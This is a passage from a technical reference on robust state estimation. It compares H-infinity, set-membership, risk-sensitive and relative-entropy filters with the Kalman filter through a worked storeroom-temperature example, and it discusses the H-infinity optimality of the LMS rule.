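A superscript −1 marks an inverse, and the matrix L selects the quantities the engineer wants to estimate. The Kalman update of P is the same as in the first table of this reference, but written in terms of information, which is the inverse of P. Each measurement adds HᵀR⁻¹H to the information. The H-infinity filter then subtracts γ⁻²LᵀL, which makes the next P⁻ larger and the next gain higher. As γ grows, the subtracted term approaches zero and the filter approaches the Kalman filter. In *Robust Filtering*, Einicke (1995) also finds that the two filters have the same structure and gain formula and differ only in the quadratic term of the Riccati equation.

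A Kalman filter gives the same estimate of a car's position whether or not the navigator also wants its velocity. With an H-infinity filter, the position estimate can change if the navigator also wants velocity, because the subtraction brings L into the recursion. The subtraction also means that P is no longer an error variance, so an engineer who wants error bars has to compute them separately.

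*Array Algorithms for Estimation* (Hassibi, Kailath and Sayed, 2000) gives a second version for prediction, which must produce its estimate before the measurement arrives. It uses the same Riccati equation, but the subtraction also enters the gain. In the storeroom with 1/γ² = 0.9, the steady gain is 0.243 for the filtered version and 0.311 for the prediction version.

The subtracted term has the form of a measurement from a fictitious sensor whose noise variance is −γ². No random variable has a negative variance, so *Linear estimation in Krein spaces. I. Theory* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1996) rebuilds linear estimation in a Krein space, where the squared length of a vector can be negative. In that space, an H-infinity filter is a Kalman filter. The companion paper, *Linear estimation in Krein spaces. Part II. Applications* (1996), derives H-infinity filtering, quadratic games and risk-sensitive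 estimation, which penalises large errors exponentially, as special cases of this theory. The main benefit for engineers was being able to adapt thirty years of methods for computing Kalman filters.

### When the filter exists

An H-infinity filter for a given γ exists only if the updated P stays positive at every step. In the storeroom, each reading adds one unit of information and the filter subtracts 1/γ², so the condition is

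1/P⁻ + 1 − 1/γ² > 0.

The condition always holds if γ is at least 1. Suppose an engineer asks for a slightly stronger guarantee, with 1/γ² = 1.01, and knows the starting temperature exactly, so P⁻ starts at zero. Every reading now causes a net loss of information. P⁻ climbs to 63 after 156 steps and to 173 after 157, which is above the limit of 100, so the condition fails.

An engineer watching the gain would not notice the condition fail, because the gain is 0.994 at that step and then rises slowly past 1. If the recursion continued, the gain would reach about 58 some 80 steps later and about −380 one step after that.

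Sayed, Hassibi and Kailath (1996), in *Inertia Properties of Indefinite Quadratic Forms*, explain why the formulas keep producing numbers. Ordinary least squares minimises a bowl-shaped function, so the point of zero slope is always the minimum. A negative weight can turn the bowl into a saddle. The equations still find the point of zero slope, but that point is not a minimum, and the guarantee no longer follows from it.

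The game also explains the failure at step 157 directly. If the temperature rises along the first quarter of a sine wave and the thermometer errors exactly cancel the rise, every reading equals the starting temperature. A fall of the same size could have produced the same readings, so no estimator can do better in the worst case than to report no change. The estimation error then has the same energy as the thermometer errors. The only other disturbance energy comes from the temperature's movement, and it is smaller when the movement is slower. Spread over 157 steps, the movement adds about 1 per cent, so the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy reaches 1/1.01, the level the engineer wanted to stay below.

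Missing data can break the condition even when γ is above 1. With 1/γ² = 0.9, the storeroom filter has a steady-state P⁻ of 0.32. If the thermometer is disconnected, the filter still subtracts 0.9 units of information per step but receives none. P⁻ rises to 0.46, 0.80 and 2.88 over the first three missed readings, and the condition fails at the fourth. A Kalman filter's P⁻ would grow by only 0.01 per missed reading.

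In *A Framework for State-Space Estimation with Uncertain Models*, Sayed (2001) regards this as a serious limitation for real-time filters. Statisticians often regularise a least-squares problem by adding a positive term to keep its solution stable. The H-infinity filter subtracts a term instead, which Sayed calls de-regularisation. The engineer has to test the condition at every step. If it fails, the guarantee no longer holds and the filter can diverge. Raising γ usually restores the condition but reduces the robustness that motivated the design.

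Hassibi, Kailath and Sayed partly remedy this with algorithms that have the test built in. These update square roots of the matrices by hyperbolic rotations, which preserve a difference of squares, whereas ordinary rotations preserve a sum. The required rotation exists exactly when the filter does, so if no filter exists, the algorithm stops instead of returning a meaningless gain. But the researchers caution that the numerical behaviour of hyperbolic rotations needs further study.

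The smallest achievable γ is hard to compute. Luo and Hoteit point out that it depends on the length of the run as well as on the system and its starting conditions. Designers therefore usually pick a value, check that a filter exists, and adjust. Luo and Hoteit also propose a variant that replaces the bound over the whole run with a separate bound at each step, so the engineer can choose a new level as the data arrive.

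### The storeroom filter at four settings

In steady state, the storeroom's Riccati equation and gain are

P⁻ = P⁻/(1 + (1 − 1/γ²)P⁻) + 0.01 and K = P⁻/(1 + P⁻).

The table shows the results for four settings. In the drift column, the heater's steady rise of 0.1 degrees again replaces the random steps. The "worst energy ratio" is the largest ratio of error energy to disturbance energy that any long-lasting disturbance can produce with that gain.

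| 1/γ² | Guaranteed energy ratio γ² | Worst energy ratio | Gain | Mean squared error when the model is right | Mean squared error under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kalman filter) | none set | 1.90 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.955 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.243 | 0.152 | 0.235 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.501 | 0.338 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

The setting of 0.9 removes three quarters of the error under drift but raises the error with a correct model by 60 per cent. Raising the setting to 0.99 improves the worst energy ratio only from 1.10 to 1.01, yet more than doubles the error with a correct model. It also increases the error under drift, as assuming too much process noise did.

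At γ = 1 the subtraction cancels all the information in each reading, so P⁻ grows by 0.01 per step without limit and the gain slowly approaches 1. If the starting temperature is known, the gain reaches 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.91 after 1,000. In the limit the filter copies the thermometer. This is the most robust design possible here, because no filter can keep the ratio below 1 indefinitely. If the thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, the estimate ends up 2 degrees too high whatever the gain.

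A worst-case guarantee can be weak in a particular case. Under drift, the heater and the thermometer noise each contribute an average of 1 unit of disturbance energy per step. At the setting of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a mean squared error of at most about 2.2, which is worse than using the raw thermometer, while the actual error is 0.235. Most of the benefit comes from the higher gain rather than the bound. With the stronger heater from the previous section, which adds 0.5 degrees a step, the same filter has a mean squared error of about 2.6, and only a smaller γ would reduce it.

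*Robust Prediction, Filtering and Smoothing* compares a worst-case design to a shoe made large enough for the rare big foot, so that it fits most people badly. Shen and Deng call H-infinity filters "overconservative" for the same reason. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) derives general bounds relating a filter's error under attack to its ordinary error.

An H-infinity design can gain more when the Kalman filter it replaces is more fragile. Hassibi and Kailath (2001), in *H∞ bounds for least-squares estimators*, prove that a Kalman filter amplifies disturbance energy at most fourfold in its filtered estimates. In the storeroom, the worst ratio is 2 − K, which gives the 1.90 in the table. Bolzern, Colaneri and colleagues, in *Guaranteed H robustness bounds for Wiener filtering and prediction*, also find that ordinary Kalman filters are notably robust when estimating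 the noise-free measurement. Hassibi and Kailath warn that the amplification can be much larger for predictions.

### The same filter with more process noise

At the 0.9 setting, the steady-state filter is the same as a Kalman filter with its assumed process noise q raised from 0.01 to 0.078, so the errors and the worst energy ratio are also the same. This value of q comes from the steady-state relation q = K²/(1 − K), with a gain K of 0.243. The 0.99 setting corresponds to a q of about 0.50.

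Poveda, Grivel and colleagues (2012), in *Kalman vs H∞ Filter in Terms of Convergence and Accuracy*, derive the general relation by comparing the two Riccati equations. If the engineer wants to estimate the whole state, the H-infinity filter is a Kalman filter with extra process noise, which the filter recalculates at every step. In the storeroom the extra noise is

(P′)²/(γ² − P′), where P′ = P⁻/(1 + P⁻)

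is the error variance that a Kalman filter would report after the reading. At the setting of 0.9, this comes to 0.068, which brings the total to 0.078. The expression also shows how the filter breaks down. As P′ approaches γ², the extra noise grows without limit, and beyond that point it would have to be negative.

Luo and Hoteit start from ensemble Kalman filters, which weather forecasters use because a full covariance matrix for the atmosphere would be too large to handle. These filters estimate the covariance from a set of parallel model runs, and forecasters routinely inflate the estimate. Luo and Hoteit show that an ensemble filter with certain kinds of inflation is essentially an ensemble version of their H-infinity filter.

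So for the storeroom in steady state, an engineer could get the same filter as the H-infinity design by turning up q. The H-infinity method adds a way to choose q and a proven bound on the resulting filter's performance. The bound follows from the gain, so a filter tuned by hand to the same gain also satisfies it. The method doesn't reveal how strong the heater is, so the engineer has to guess γ instead of q.

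The H-infinity filter is equivalent to a Kalman filter with a fixed inflation only in steady state. If the engineer starts with no idea of the temperature, both filters use a gain of 1 for the first reading. For the second, a Kalman filter with a fixed q of 0.078 has a gain of 0.52, while the H-infinity filter at 0.9 has a gain of 0.91. The H-infinity filter's extra noise depends on its current uncertainty, and after the first reading it is 9, more than a hundred times its steady value. This makes the filter much slower to start averaging out thermometer noise.

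With several states, the extra noise becomes a matrix that an engineer would be unlikely to choose by hand. In Poveda and colleagues' formula, it is largest in the directions where the filter is already most uncertain, which may not be where the model is wrong. In Doyle's example, extra noise restored the stability margin only when the designer added it to the state that the control error disturbed. P and L determine where an H-infinity filter adds its extra noise, and neither contains information about which part of the model to doubt.

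A simpler method, which Einicke calls the fake Riccati technique, is to solve the steady-state Riccati equation with a larger assumed process noise. Under standard conditions the resulting filter is stable, and the designer doesn't have to test an existence condition as it runs.

### Disturbances and wrong model matrices

The H-infinity bound covers every disturbance sequence, but it takes the matrices F, H and L as exactly known. De Souza treats systems with uncertain parameters as a separate problem for this reason. One can try to count a wrong parameter as a disturbance. If the true coefficient is f + δ and the filter uses f, then

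x(t+1) = f x(t) + [δ x(t) + w(t)],

and the bracket takes the place of the process noise. The bound still holds with this larger disturbance. The trouble is that the disturbance now depends on the state, so a limit on the ratio no longer limits the error unless something else limits the state.

Suppose a chemical reaction heats the storeroom, so that its temperature above the outside air grows by 2 per cent at every step, while the filter assumes no change. The Kalman filter's estimate of this temperature difference eventually stays about 16 per cent too low, and the H-infinity filter's estimate, at the 0.9 setting, about 6 per cent too low. Because these percentages hold steady while the temperature rises, both errors grow without limit in degrees. The H-infinity bound always holds, because the disturbance energy grows as well.

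The missing step is an argument that the state stays bounded. If the true system is stable, the energy of x is at most some multiple of the energy of w, which in turn limits the error. A controller that acts on the estimate makes this harder to show, because the estimation error then affects the state, and the disturbance depends on the state. The small-gain theorem, which Zames published in the 1960s, guarantees that such a loop is stable if the amplifications around it multiply to less than 1. An H-infinity bound limits one of these factors, but the designer also needs bounds on the model error and the rest of the loop.

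Sayed builds the uncertainty into the design instead. The true matrices may differ from the nominal ones by MΔE, where M and E specify which parameters are in doubt and by how much, and Δ is any matrix of size at most 1. At each step the filter minimises the worst-case regularised squared error over all these models. The result again resembles a Kalman filter, but with corrected matrices. It needs no existence test because it adds regularisation where the H-infinity filter removes it. Its error variance stays bounded if the system is quadratically stable, meaning that a single measure of the state's energy shrinks under every allowed model, so this guarantee does not cover the reaction in the storeroom.

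An ordinary H-infinity filter may still handle wrong parameters better than a Kalman filter in a particular system. Shen and Deng simulated a damped oscillator, estimated its position from velocity measurements, and varied its frequency and damping away from the values used to design the filters. The H-infinity filter's error spectrum had lower peaks than the Kalman filter's. They also report that the H-infinity filter gave better estimates when the noise statistics were known. That can happen in a single run, but on average a correctly designed Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error under those conditions.

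### The least-mean-squares rule

An H-infinity filter was already in wide use when the theory appeared. In 1960, the year of Kalman's paper, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule for adjusting the weights of an adaptive filter. Engineers use such filters to cancel noise and to correct distortion in communication channels. The rule assumes that each output is a weighted sum of known inputs plus noise,

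y(t) = h(t)ᵀθ + v(t),

where h(t) is the list of inputs and θ the list of unknown weights. After each output, it moves the estimate θ̂ a small distance in the direction that reduces the squared error:

θ̂(new) = θ̂ + μ h (y − hᵀθ̂).

The number μ is the learning rate. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1993) proved in *LMS is H^∞ optimal* that LMS exactly minimises the largest possible ratio of prediction error energy to disturbance energy. For decades, engineers had regarded LMS as an approximation that needs less computation than recursive least squares, which finds the weights that best fit all past data.

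The bound takes only a few lines of algebra. Let ε = hᵀ(θ − θ̂) be the error in predicting the noise-free output, and let D = |θ − θ̂|²/μ measure how far the weights are from the truth. One update changes D to

D(new) = D − 2ε(ε + v) + μ|h|²(ε + v)².

If μ|h|² is at most 1, the last term is at most (ε + v)², and multiplying out gives D(new) − D ≤ v² − ε². D can never fall below zero, so adding up all the steps yields

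Σε² ≤ |θ − θ̂₀|²/μ + Σv².

The energy of the prediction errors never exceeds that of the disturbances, which here are the noise and the error in the starting weights. This holds for any noise distribution, and the noise may include modelling errors.

*H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1993) explains why no other rule can guarantee a smaller ratio. The noise can make every output equal the prediction from the starting weights. The estimator then has no reason to change those weights, so its prediction error is as large as the noise at every step, and the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 1.

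Recursive least squares has no such protection. It is a Kalman filter with no process noise, like the storeroom filter that diverges, and its gain shrinks as data accumulate. In an example with one weight and inputs of +1 or −1, Hassibi and colleagues found that the worst-case amplification of recursive least squares rose with the number of observations, while that of LMS stayed at 1. The worst disturbance for recursive least squares interferes with the true output early on and then dies away. By then the gain is too small for the filter to correct its estimate quickly. Under the same disturbance, the prediction error of LMS went to zero.

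The result doesn't help an engineer choose the learning rate μ. Every μ below the limit is optimal for its own problem, because μ also determines how heavily an error in the starting weights counts. The storeroom example shows how much this optimality depends on which disturbances are allowed. With a single input fixed at 1, LMS is the storeroom filter with a constant gain, so a gain of 0.095 is H-infinity optimal for predicting a temperature that never changes. If the temperature can also change, with q = 0.01 setting how heavily those changes count, the same gain lets the prediction error energy reach 2.1 times the disturbance energy.

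Hassibi and colleagues extend a weaker form of the result to backpropagation, the method for computing the gradients that train neural networks. If the starting weights are close enough to the true ones and the disturbances are small enough, the energy ratio stays as close to 1 as desired. Far from the true weights, training can get stuck in a local minimum and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The extension applies mainly to data that arrive in real time and are used once. It does not cover repeated training on stored examples, which is how agents such as PlaNet learn their world models.

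## Theory: set-membership estimators

An H-infinity bound limits the error energy over a whole run, relative to the energy of the disturbances, but it doesn't show how far off the current estimate could be. A set-membership estimator does, but it needs a stronger assumption, which is that each disturbance stays within a limit the engineer states. The estimator returns every state consistent with those limits and the readings so far. As long as the limits hold, this set contains the true state, and the engineer doesn't have to specify any probabilities.

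### One cycle

Suppose the storeroom engineer replaces the two noise variances with two bounds. The temperature moves by at most 0.15 degrees between readings, and the thermometer is off by at most 2 degrees. In degrees above 20, the temperature currently lies somewhere in [0, 1]. One cycle has three steps:

1. Push the set through the dynamics. The model predicts no change, so the set is still [0, 1].
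2. Enlarge it by the disturbance bound, which gives [−0.15, 1.15].
3. Intersect it with the states that the measurement allows. A reading of 2.6 means a true temperature between 0.6 and 4.6, and the overlap is [0.6, 1.15].

For any interval [a, b], movement bound W, thermometer bound V and reading y, the cycle is

[a, b] → [max(a − W, y − V), min(b + W, y + V)].

The first step can also allow for an uncertain parameter, which the H-infinity filter assumes is known exactly. If a chemical reaction raises the temperature by 0 to 2 per cent per step, the interval [10, 11] becomes [10, 11.22] before the enlargement.

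Now suppose the thermometer reads 3.5 instead of 2.6. The true temperature would have to be between 1.5 and 5.5, which doesn't overlap [−0.15, 1.15], so the set is empty. No disturbance within the bounds could have produced this reading, so the starting interval, one of the two bounds or the model itself must be wrong, although the empty set doesn't show which.

A Kalman filter has no such built-in way to refute its model, because Gaussian noise makes every reading possible. With an estimate of 0.5, it would treat the reading of 3.5 as an innovation of about 2.9 standard deviations, move the estimate to 0.79 and still report an error variance of 0.095. An engineer can add a chi-squared test, but has to choose its threshold and accept some false alarms.

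The difference is large when the engineer is sure that the temperature is constant but someone leaves the heater on, which is the case that made the Kalman filter diverge. If the thermometer errors are spread evenly between −2 and 2, a set-membership estimator with a movement bound of zero would typically have an empty set after about 15 readings. By the 82nd reading, the set would be empty whatever the errors were within that range.

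With a movement bound of 0.15, the heater's rise of 0.1 degrees per step is an allowed disturbance. The set then always contains the true temperature and is about 1.6 degrees wide on average. The original Kalman filter's 95 per cent interval is 1.2 degrees wide and misses the true temperature more than nine times in ten.

The assumptions can be wrong even if the set never becomes empty. Suppose the temperature is constant, and the thermometer reads 2 degrees high with a further random error of up to 1 degree. If the estimator uses the same thermometer bound of 2 degrees and assumes the temperature doesn't change, the set settles on the range from 1 to 3 degrees above the true temperature. The set then excludes the true temperature, and no later reading will make it empty.

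### The first ellipsoids

*Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that an estimator can compute the new set of possible states from only the previous set and the latest measurement. The estimator tracks this set where a Kalman filter tracks a probability distribution. With several state variables, the set's exact shape can become very complicated, because each measurement may add new faces to it.

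Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered the exact set of possible states usually impractical to compute, so he calculated an ellipsoid that always contains it. The motivating problem was tracking an evasive aircraft, whose pilot doesn't manoeuvre at random but is limited by how sharply the aircraft can turn. Schweppe noted that nobody had yet evaluated how well the algorithm performed.

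Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) found a case in which the ellipsoid is exact. They limited the total disturbance energy, weighted in the same way as in the H-infinity bound, to a fixed budget E. In the storeroom, the possible temperatures are then those with

(x − x̂)²/P ≤ E − Σe²/S,

where x̂ and P come from the ordinary Kalman filter, and the sum adds up the squared innovations that the chi-squared test uses. Here the data do affect the reported uncertainty, but in an unexpected direction. Large innovations shrink the set, because they use up the budget and leave less energy for other errors. If the sum exceeds E, no state is left, and the engineer knows that the model or the budget is wrong.

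An energy budget only loosely limits the error at any particular moment, though. Over 50 readings from a correct storeroom model, the disturbances use about 100 units of energy on average, of which the innovations account for about 50. All the remaining energy might have gone into the current error, so with E = 100 the set extends about 2.2 degrees on either side of the estimate, compared with a typical error of only 1 degree for a single thermometer reading.

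Bertsekas and Rhodes considered energy limits of little practical use and thought a separate limit at each instant far more natural. For such limits, they could compute only an ellipsoid containing the set of possible states. Unlike the gain of Schweppe's filter, their filter's gain can be calculated in advance and settles to a constant value.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

With one state variable, all these sets are intervals. With several, the engineer has to choose a shape that a computer can update quickly. Many recent designs use the zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with flat faces. It consists of all the points

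c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are called generators. A constrained zonotope also requires the βs to satisfy some linear equations. This lets it represent any convex polytope, meaning any bounded convex shape with flat faces.

*Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (Rego, Raffo and colleagues, 2019) compares how well these shapes handle the three steps for linear systems.

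| Shape | Push through the dynamics | Enlarge by the disturbance | Intersect with a measurement | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | too large | exact | usually too large | lowest |
| Ellipsoid | exact | too large | too large | low, and fixed |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | too large | low, but generators accumulate |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact | moderate, but generators and equations accumulate |
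| General polytope | exact | exact | exact | very high beyond a few variables |

"Too large" means that the estimator has to replace the true set with a bigger one of the permitted shape. The guarantee still holds, but the excess can build up over repeated steps, which engineers call the wrapping effect. In an undamped oscillator, for example, position and velocity, suitably scaled, might rotate 45 degrees around the origin at each step. One step turns a square set of states onto its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. The next step rotates that box, so the estimator has to enclose it in a larger one. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

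A rotated ellipsoid is still an ellipsoid, but the part of an ellipsoid that is consistent with a new measurement usually is not. The estimator has to enclose that part in a new ellipsoid, which also contains states the measurement ruled out. If a measurement rules out half of a disc, the smallest ellipse around the remaining half still has 77 per cent of the disc's area. The problem gets worse with more variables. In ten dimensions, ruling out half of a ball reduces the volume of the smallest enclosing ellipsoid by only about 5 per cent.

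Zonotopes avoid both problems in the prediction step, where enlarging the set only means adding the disturbance's generators to the list. The list grows at every step, so the estimator has to shorten it regularly by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One puts a box around the surplus generators, which brings back the wrapping effect. The other stretches the remaining generators to cover the surplus, which can distort the shape increasingly over time. In some of the paper's test problems, using a single method throughout made the set grow explosively. The paper's own method looks one step ahead and picks the better option for each generator. It usually gave much tighter sets for about 10 per cent more computing time, though it did worse on two types of problem.

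Nonlinear dynamics also make the set larger than necessary. The estimator usually replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and enlarges the set to cover the approximation error, which grows with the size of the set. Rego and colleagues developed two such methods for constrained zonotopes. *The Invariant Zonotopic Set-Membership Filter for State Estimation on Groups* (2025) adapts a technique from high-precision navigation to zonotopes.

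An oversized set also makes refutation less likely. If the storeroom estimator had rounded its prediction up to [−0.5, 1.6], the reading of 3.5 would have left [1.5, 1.6] instead of an empty set. The engineer would have seen a very precise estimate and no warning.

### Bounds that are too small or too large

The guarantee depends entirely on the bounds. Suppose, for example, that the storeroom temperature is constant, the engineer allows for no change, and the thermometer errors are spread evenly up to their limit. With a correct limit of 2 degrees, the set has an average width of 8/(n + 1) after n readings. After 100 readings, that is 0.08 degrees, smaller than the 0.12-degree standard error of a plain average of the same readings.

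If the true limit is 2.1 degrees, the engineer's bound is 5 per cent too small. The set then probably excludes the true temperature by the 15th reading, but has only an even chance of being empty by the 35th. In between, the estimator may report a narrow interval as certain when it does not contain the true temperature. By the 100th reading, the set is empty in about 95 per cent of runs.

A wrong starting set can do the same damage immediately. Cong, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters*, give an example in which the state starts in [−1, 1] but the engineer assumes [0, 2]. If the first reading restricts the state to [−2, −1], the resulting set is empty, and every later set is empty too because no states remain to propagate through the dynamics. Under mild conditions, the effect of a bad starting guess on a Kalman filter gradually fades. Cong and colleagues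 restore this property by basing the set-membership filter on outer sets that depend on the measurements but not on the starting guess. Another defence, which also helps against occasional faulty readings, is to keep every state consistent with all but a chosen number of the readings.

Choosing generous bounds is the obvious precaution, but it limits how narrow the set can become. If the assumed error limit is 3 degrees and the true limit is 2, the set always contains the temperature but never becomes narrower than 2 degrees, however many readings arrive. A set-membership estimator narrows its set only when a reading comes close to contradicting it. A thermometer that is much more accurate than its stated bound never produces such readings, so the estimator cannot use the extra accuracy.

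Gaussian noise has no limit, so an engineer has to pick a cut-off. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, about one thermometer reading in 22 has an error that exceeds it. A cut-off of five standard deviations reduces that to fewer than one in a million, but if the engineer also uses it for the temperature's movement, the set is about 9 degrees wide on average. The Kalman filter's 95 per cent interval is 1.2 degrees wide, and it is correct when the model is correct. Set-membership methods therefore suit disturbances with a real physical limit, such as rounding errors or how hard an aircraft can turn.

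### Learning the dynamics from data

Engineers often don't know the dynamics well enough to write down a set, but they can assume the form of the dynamics and keep every parameter value consistent with recorded data. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) proves that if the noise has a known bound and comes close to that bound often enough, the parameter error shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of time steps. The storeroom's 8/(n + 1) is a simple case of this. With Gaussian noise, no method can in general do better than 1/√T. If the assumed bound is larger than the true one, *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows that the parameter set shrinks only to within a margin of the true values, proportional to the gap between the two bounds.

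Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, replace the limit on each disturbance with a bound on the noise's covariance over the whole recording, which is possible even for Gaussian noise. The resulting set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. Their method needs dynamics that are linear in the unknown parameters and recordings of the full state. Wrong assumptions have much the same effects as in the storeroom. Overstating the noise covariance may keep the set from ever shrinking to a single answer, and understating it eventually makes the set empty. Brändle and colleagues suggest using this as a check on the assumed noise.

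They also need the noise to be random. If a disturbance is always the same multiple of the state, no amount of data can distinguish it from a different parameter.

Other methods learn the prediction step directly. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) reports sets that are guaranteed to contain the true state and are about as large as the three-standard-deviation bounds of a Kalman filter with a fitted model. *Set-based State Estimation with Probabilistic Consistency Guarantee under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) uses zonotopes that contain the next state only with high probability, because the dynamics are uncertain.

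Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, note that earlier data-driven guarantees required known noise bounds, full state recordings and a known form for the dynamics. Their method needs only recorded inputs and noisy sensor readings. It learns a box for the readings at each time step as a function of the past inputs, balancing the size of the boxes against the number of recorded runs that leave them. It then converts each box into a set of states, allowing for sensor noise. They use the same recordings to calculate an upper bound on the probability that, at some point in a new run, the state leaves its set or the set exceeds its size limit.

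This generality requires two strong conditions. First, the sensors must be linear and, if they had no noise, would have to reveal the complete state. Otherwise the set could be infinitely large, because no model links the unmeasured quantities to the measured ones. Second, new runs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so switching on a heater after the recordings would void the guarantee. The learned sets are forecasts, because they depend on the inputs and not on the current reading. Once a reading arrives, the reading and its noise bound are enough to confine the state to a smaller box.

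### Adding probabilities to sets

After the reading of 2.6, the set of possible storeroom temperatures was [0.6, 1.15]. The set gives no reason to think 0.9 is more likely than 0.61. An engineer who needs a single number can take the midpoint, 0.875, which minimizes the worst-case error, but there is no evidence that the temperature is near it.

The lack of a ranking matters most in forecasts. Without readings, the storeroom set grows by 0.15 degrees on each side at every step, or 15 degrees over 100 steps. Under the original random model, the temperature typically moves 1 degree over the same period. The set is so wide because it allows for 100 maximum steps in the same direction, which random disturbances would almost never produce, though a heater would do something similar. Kousik (2026) explains in *Zonotents* that a robot planner that has to avoid every possible collision may find no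 safe motion, even if a collision would require a very unlikely series of disturbances.

Several designs therefore combine sets with probabilities. *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (2015) provides a theoretical basis for this by treating a set as the collection of all probability distributions confined to it, so that one theory covers both set-membership and probabilistic filters.

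The zonotopic Kalman filter of Combastel (2015), in *Zonotopes and Kalman observers*, borrows the Kalman filter's method of correction. It moves and reshapes the predicted zonotope with a gain that minimises the sum of the squared lengths of the generators. The formula is the Kalman gain with generators in place of variances. In the storeroom, the generators have lengths 0.5 and 0.15, and the gain is

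K = (0.5² + 0.15²)/(0.5² + 0.15² + 2²) = 0.064.

The reading of 2.6 gives the interval [−0.10, 1.37], which contains the exact answer, [0.6, 1.15], but is wider than the prediction before the reading. One variable is the least favourable case for this method, because the exact intersection is trivial to compute, whereas with many variables the gain replaces a demanding calculation. The result is also never empty, even for the reading of 3.5, which refuted the model in the exact calculation but gives [−0.04, 1.43] here. The engineer therefore has to test separately whether a reading was possible under the model.

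Another option is to model random and bounded errors separately. A thermometer, for example, may have random noise and a fixed calibration error that the manufacturer guarantees to be below some limit. Noack, Pfaff and Hanebeck, in *Optimal Kalman Gains for Combined Stochastic and Set-Membership State Estimation*, derive the gain that minimises the mean squared error when both kinds are present. Kousik notes that such combinations still don't rank the values within the bound by likelihood, and that the random part means no state can be ruled out any more.

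Kousik instead places a probability density directly on a zonotope, usually a Gaussian cut off at its edges. The hard limits remain, but a planner can also calculate the probability of a collision. When the list of generators gets too long, the method can drop parts of the set that carry little probability and bound the total probability dropped. In simulations of uncertain linear systems, including a sliding cup of water that might spill, the results were less conservative than those from ordinary zonotopes. However, the density determines which parts count as unlikely. If the storeroom's temperature steps are modeled as independent, the steady rise from a heater lies in the region the method may discard.

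## Theory: designs between the average case and the worst case

Several filters fall between the average-case Kalman filter and the worst-case H-infinity and set-membership filters. Most keep the Kalman filter's probabilities but let nature, the opponent in the H-infinity game, change them up to a limit set by a tuning parameter.

### Exponential penalties

The risk-sensitive filter leaves the model alone and changes the penalty for errors. Peter Whittle developed the idea for control in 1981. Where a Kalman filter minimises the average of the squared error e², a risk-sensitive filter minimises the average of

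exp(θe²/2),

and θ is the risk-sensitivity parameter. With squared errors, an error of 3 degrees counts 9 times as much as an error of 1 degree. With θ = 0.9, it counts about 37 times as much.

The resulting filter is a Kalman filter with one extra operation. After computing the variance P for the next state, it replaces P with

V = (P⁻¹ − θI)⁻¹

and uses V for the next gain and the next prediction. With θ = 1/γ², this is exactly the prediction version of the H-infinity filter. In the storeroom, θ = 0.9 gives the gain of 0.311 from the H-infinity section. One theory starts from Gaussian noise and a harsh penalty, the other from no probabilities at all, and they arrive at the same recursion.

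The H-infinity filter's existence condition also has a counterpart. For a Gaussian error with variance P, the average of exp(θe²/2) is 1/√(1 − θP), which becomes infinite when θP reaches 1, the same point at which the filter ceases to exist.

In *Robust Kalman Filtering under Model Perturbations*, Zorzi (2015) points out that θ has no explicit connection to how far the real system might depart from the model. An engineer who suspects a small heater cannot convert that suspicion into a value of θ.

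### A relative-entropy ball

Bernard Levy and Ramine Nikoukhah provided such a connection. Their filter uses relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly data from one distribution counts, on average, as evidence against another. At each step, the true joint distribution of the reading and the next state may be any distribution within a relative-entropy tolerance c of the model's. The filter minimises the mean squared error under the worst of these distributions.

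The solution is the risk-sensitive recursion, except that the filter recalculates θ at every step so that the worst-case model deviates by exactly the allowed tolerance. Zorzi shows that holding θ constant gives the risk-sensitive filter, so the relative-entropy filter is also an H-infinity filter whose γ changes from step to step.

With a single number, the filter turns out to be an old one. If s = V/P is the factor by which nature inflates the variance, the tolerance requires

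s − 1 − ln s = c

This equation uses Zorzi's units, which are twice the usual relative entropy. P doesn't appear in it, so s is the same at every step. The filter multiplies its variance by a constant, as engineers who used covariance inflation had done for decades. A tolerance of 0.031 gives a factor of 1.27 and a steady gain of 0.243, the same gain as the H-infinity filter at its 0.9 setting.

The two filters behave differently outside the steady state. When the thermometer is disconnected, the H-infinity filter's condition fails at the fourth missed reading. The relative-entropy filter's variance rises from 0.32 to 0.91 over the same four steps and keeps growing, but the filter never breaks down, because some θ always meets the tolerance. If the engineer starts with no idea of the temperature, the relative-entropy filter's gain for the second reading is 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the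 H-infinity filter, so it starts averaging out the noise much sooner.

With several states, the filter multiplies the variance p in a given direction by 1/(1 − θp). Zorzi generalizes this filter by adding a second parameter, τ, which runs from 0 to 1. Setting τ = 0 gives the original filter, which uses relative entropy. At τ = 1 the factor is exp(θp), which grows more slowly with p. In Zorzi's simulations, changing τ adjusts how conservative the filter is.

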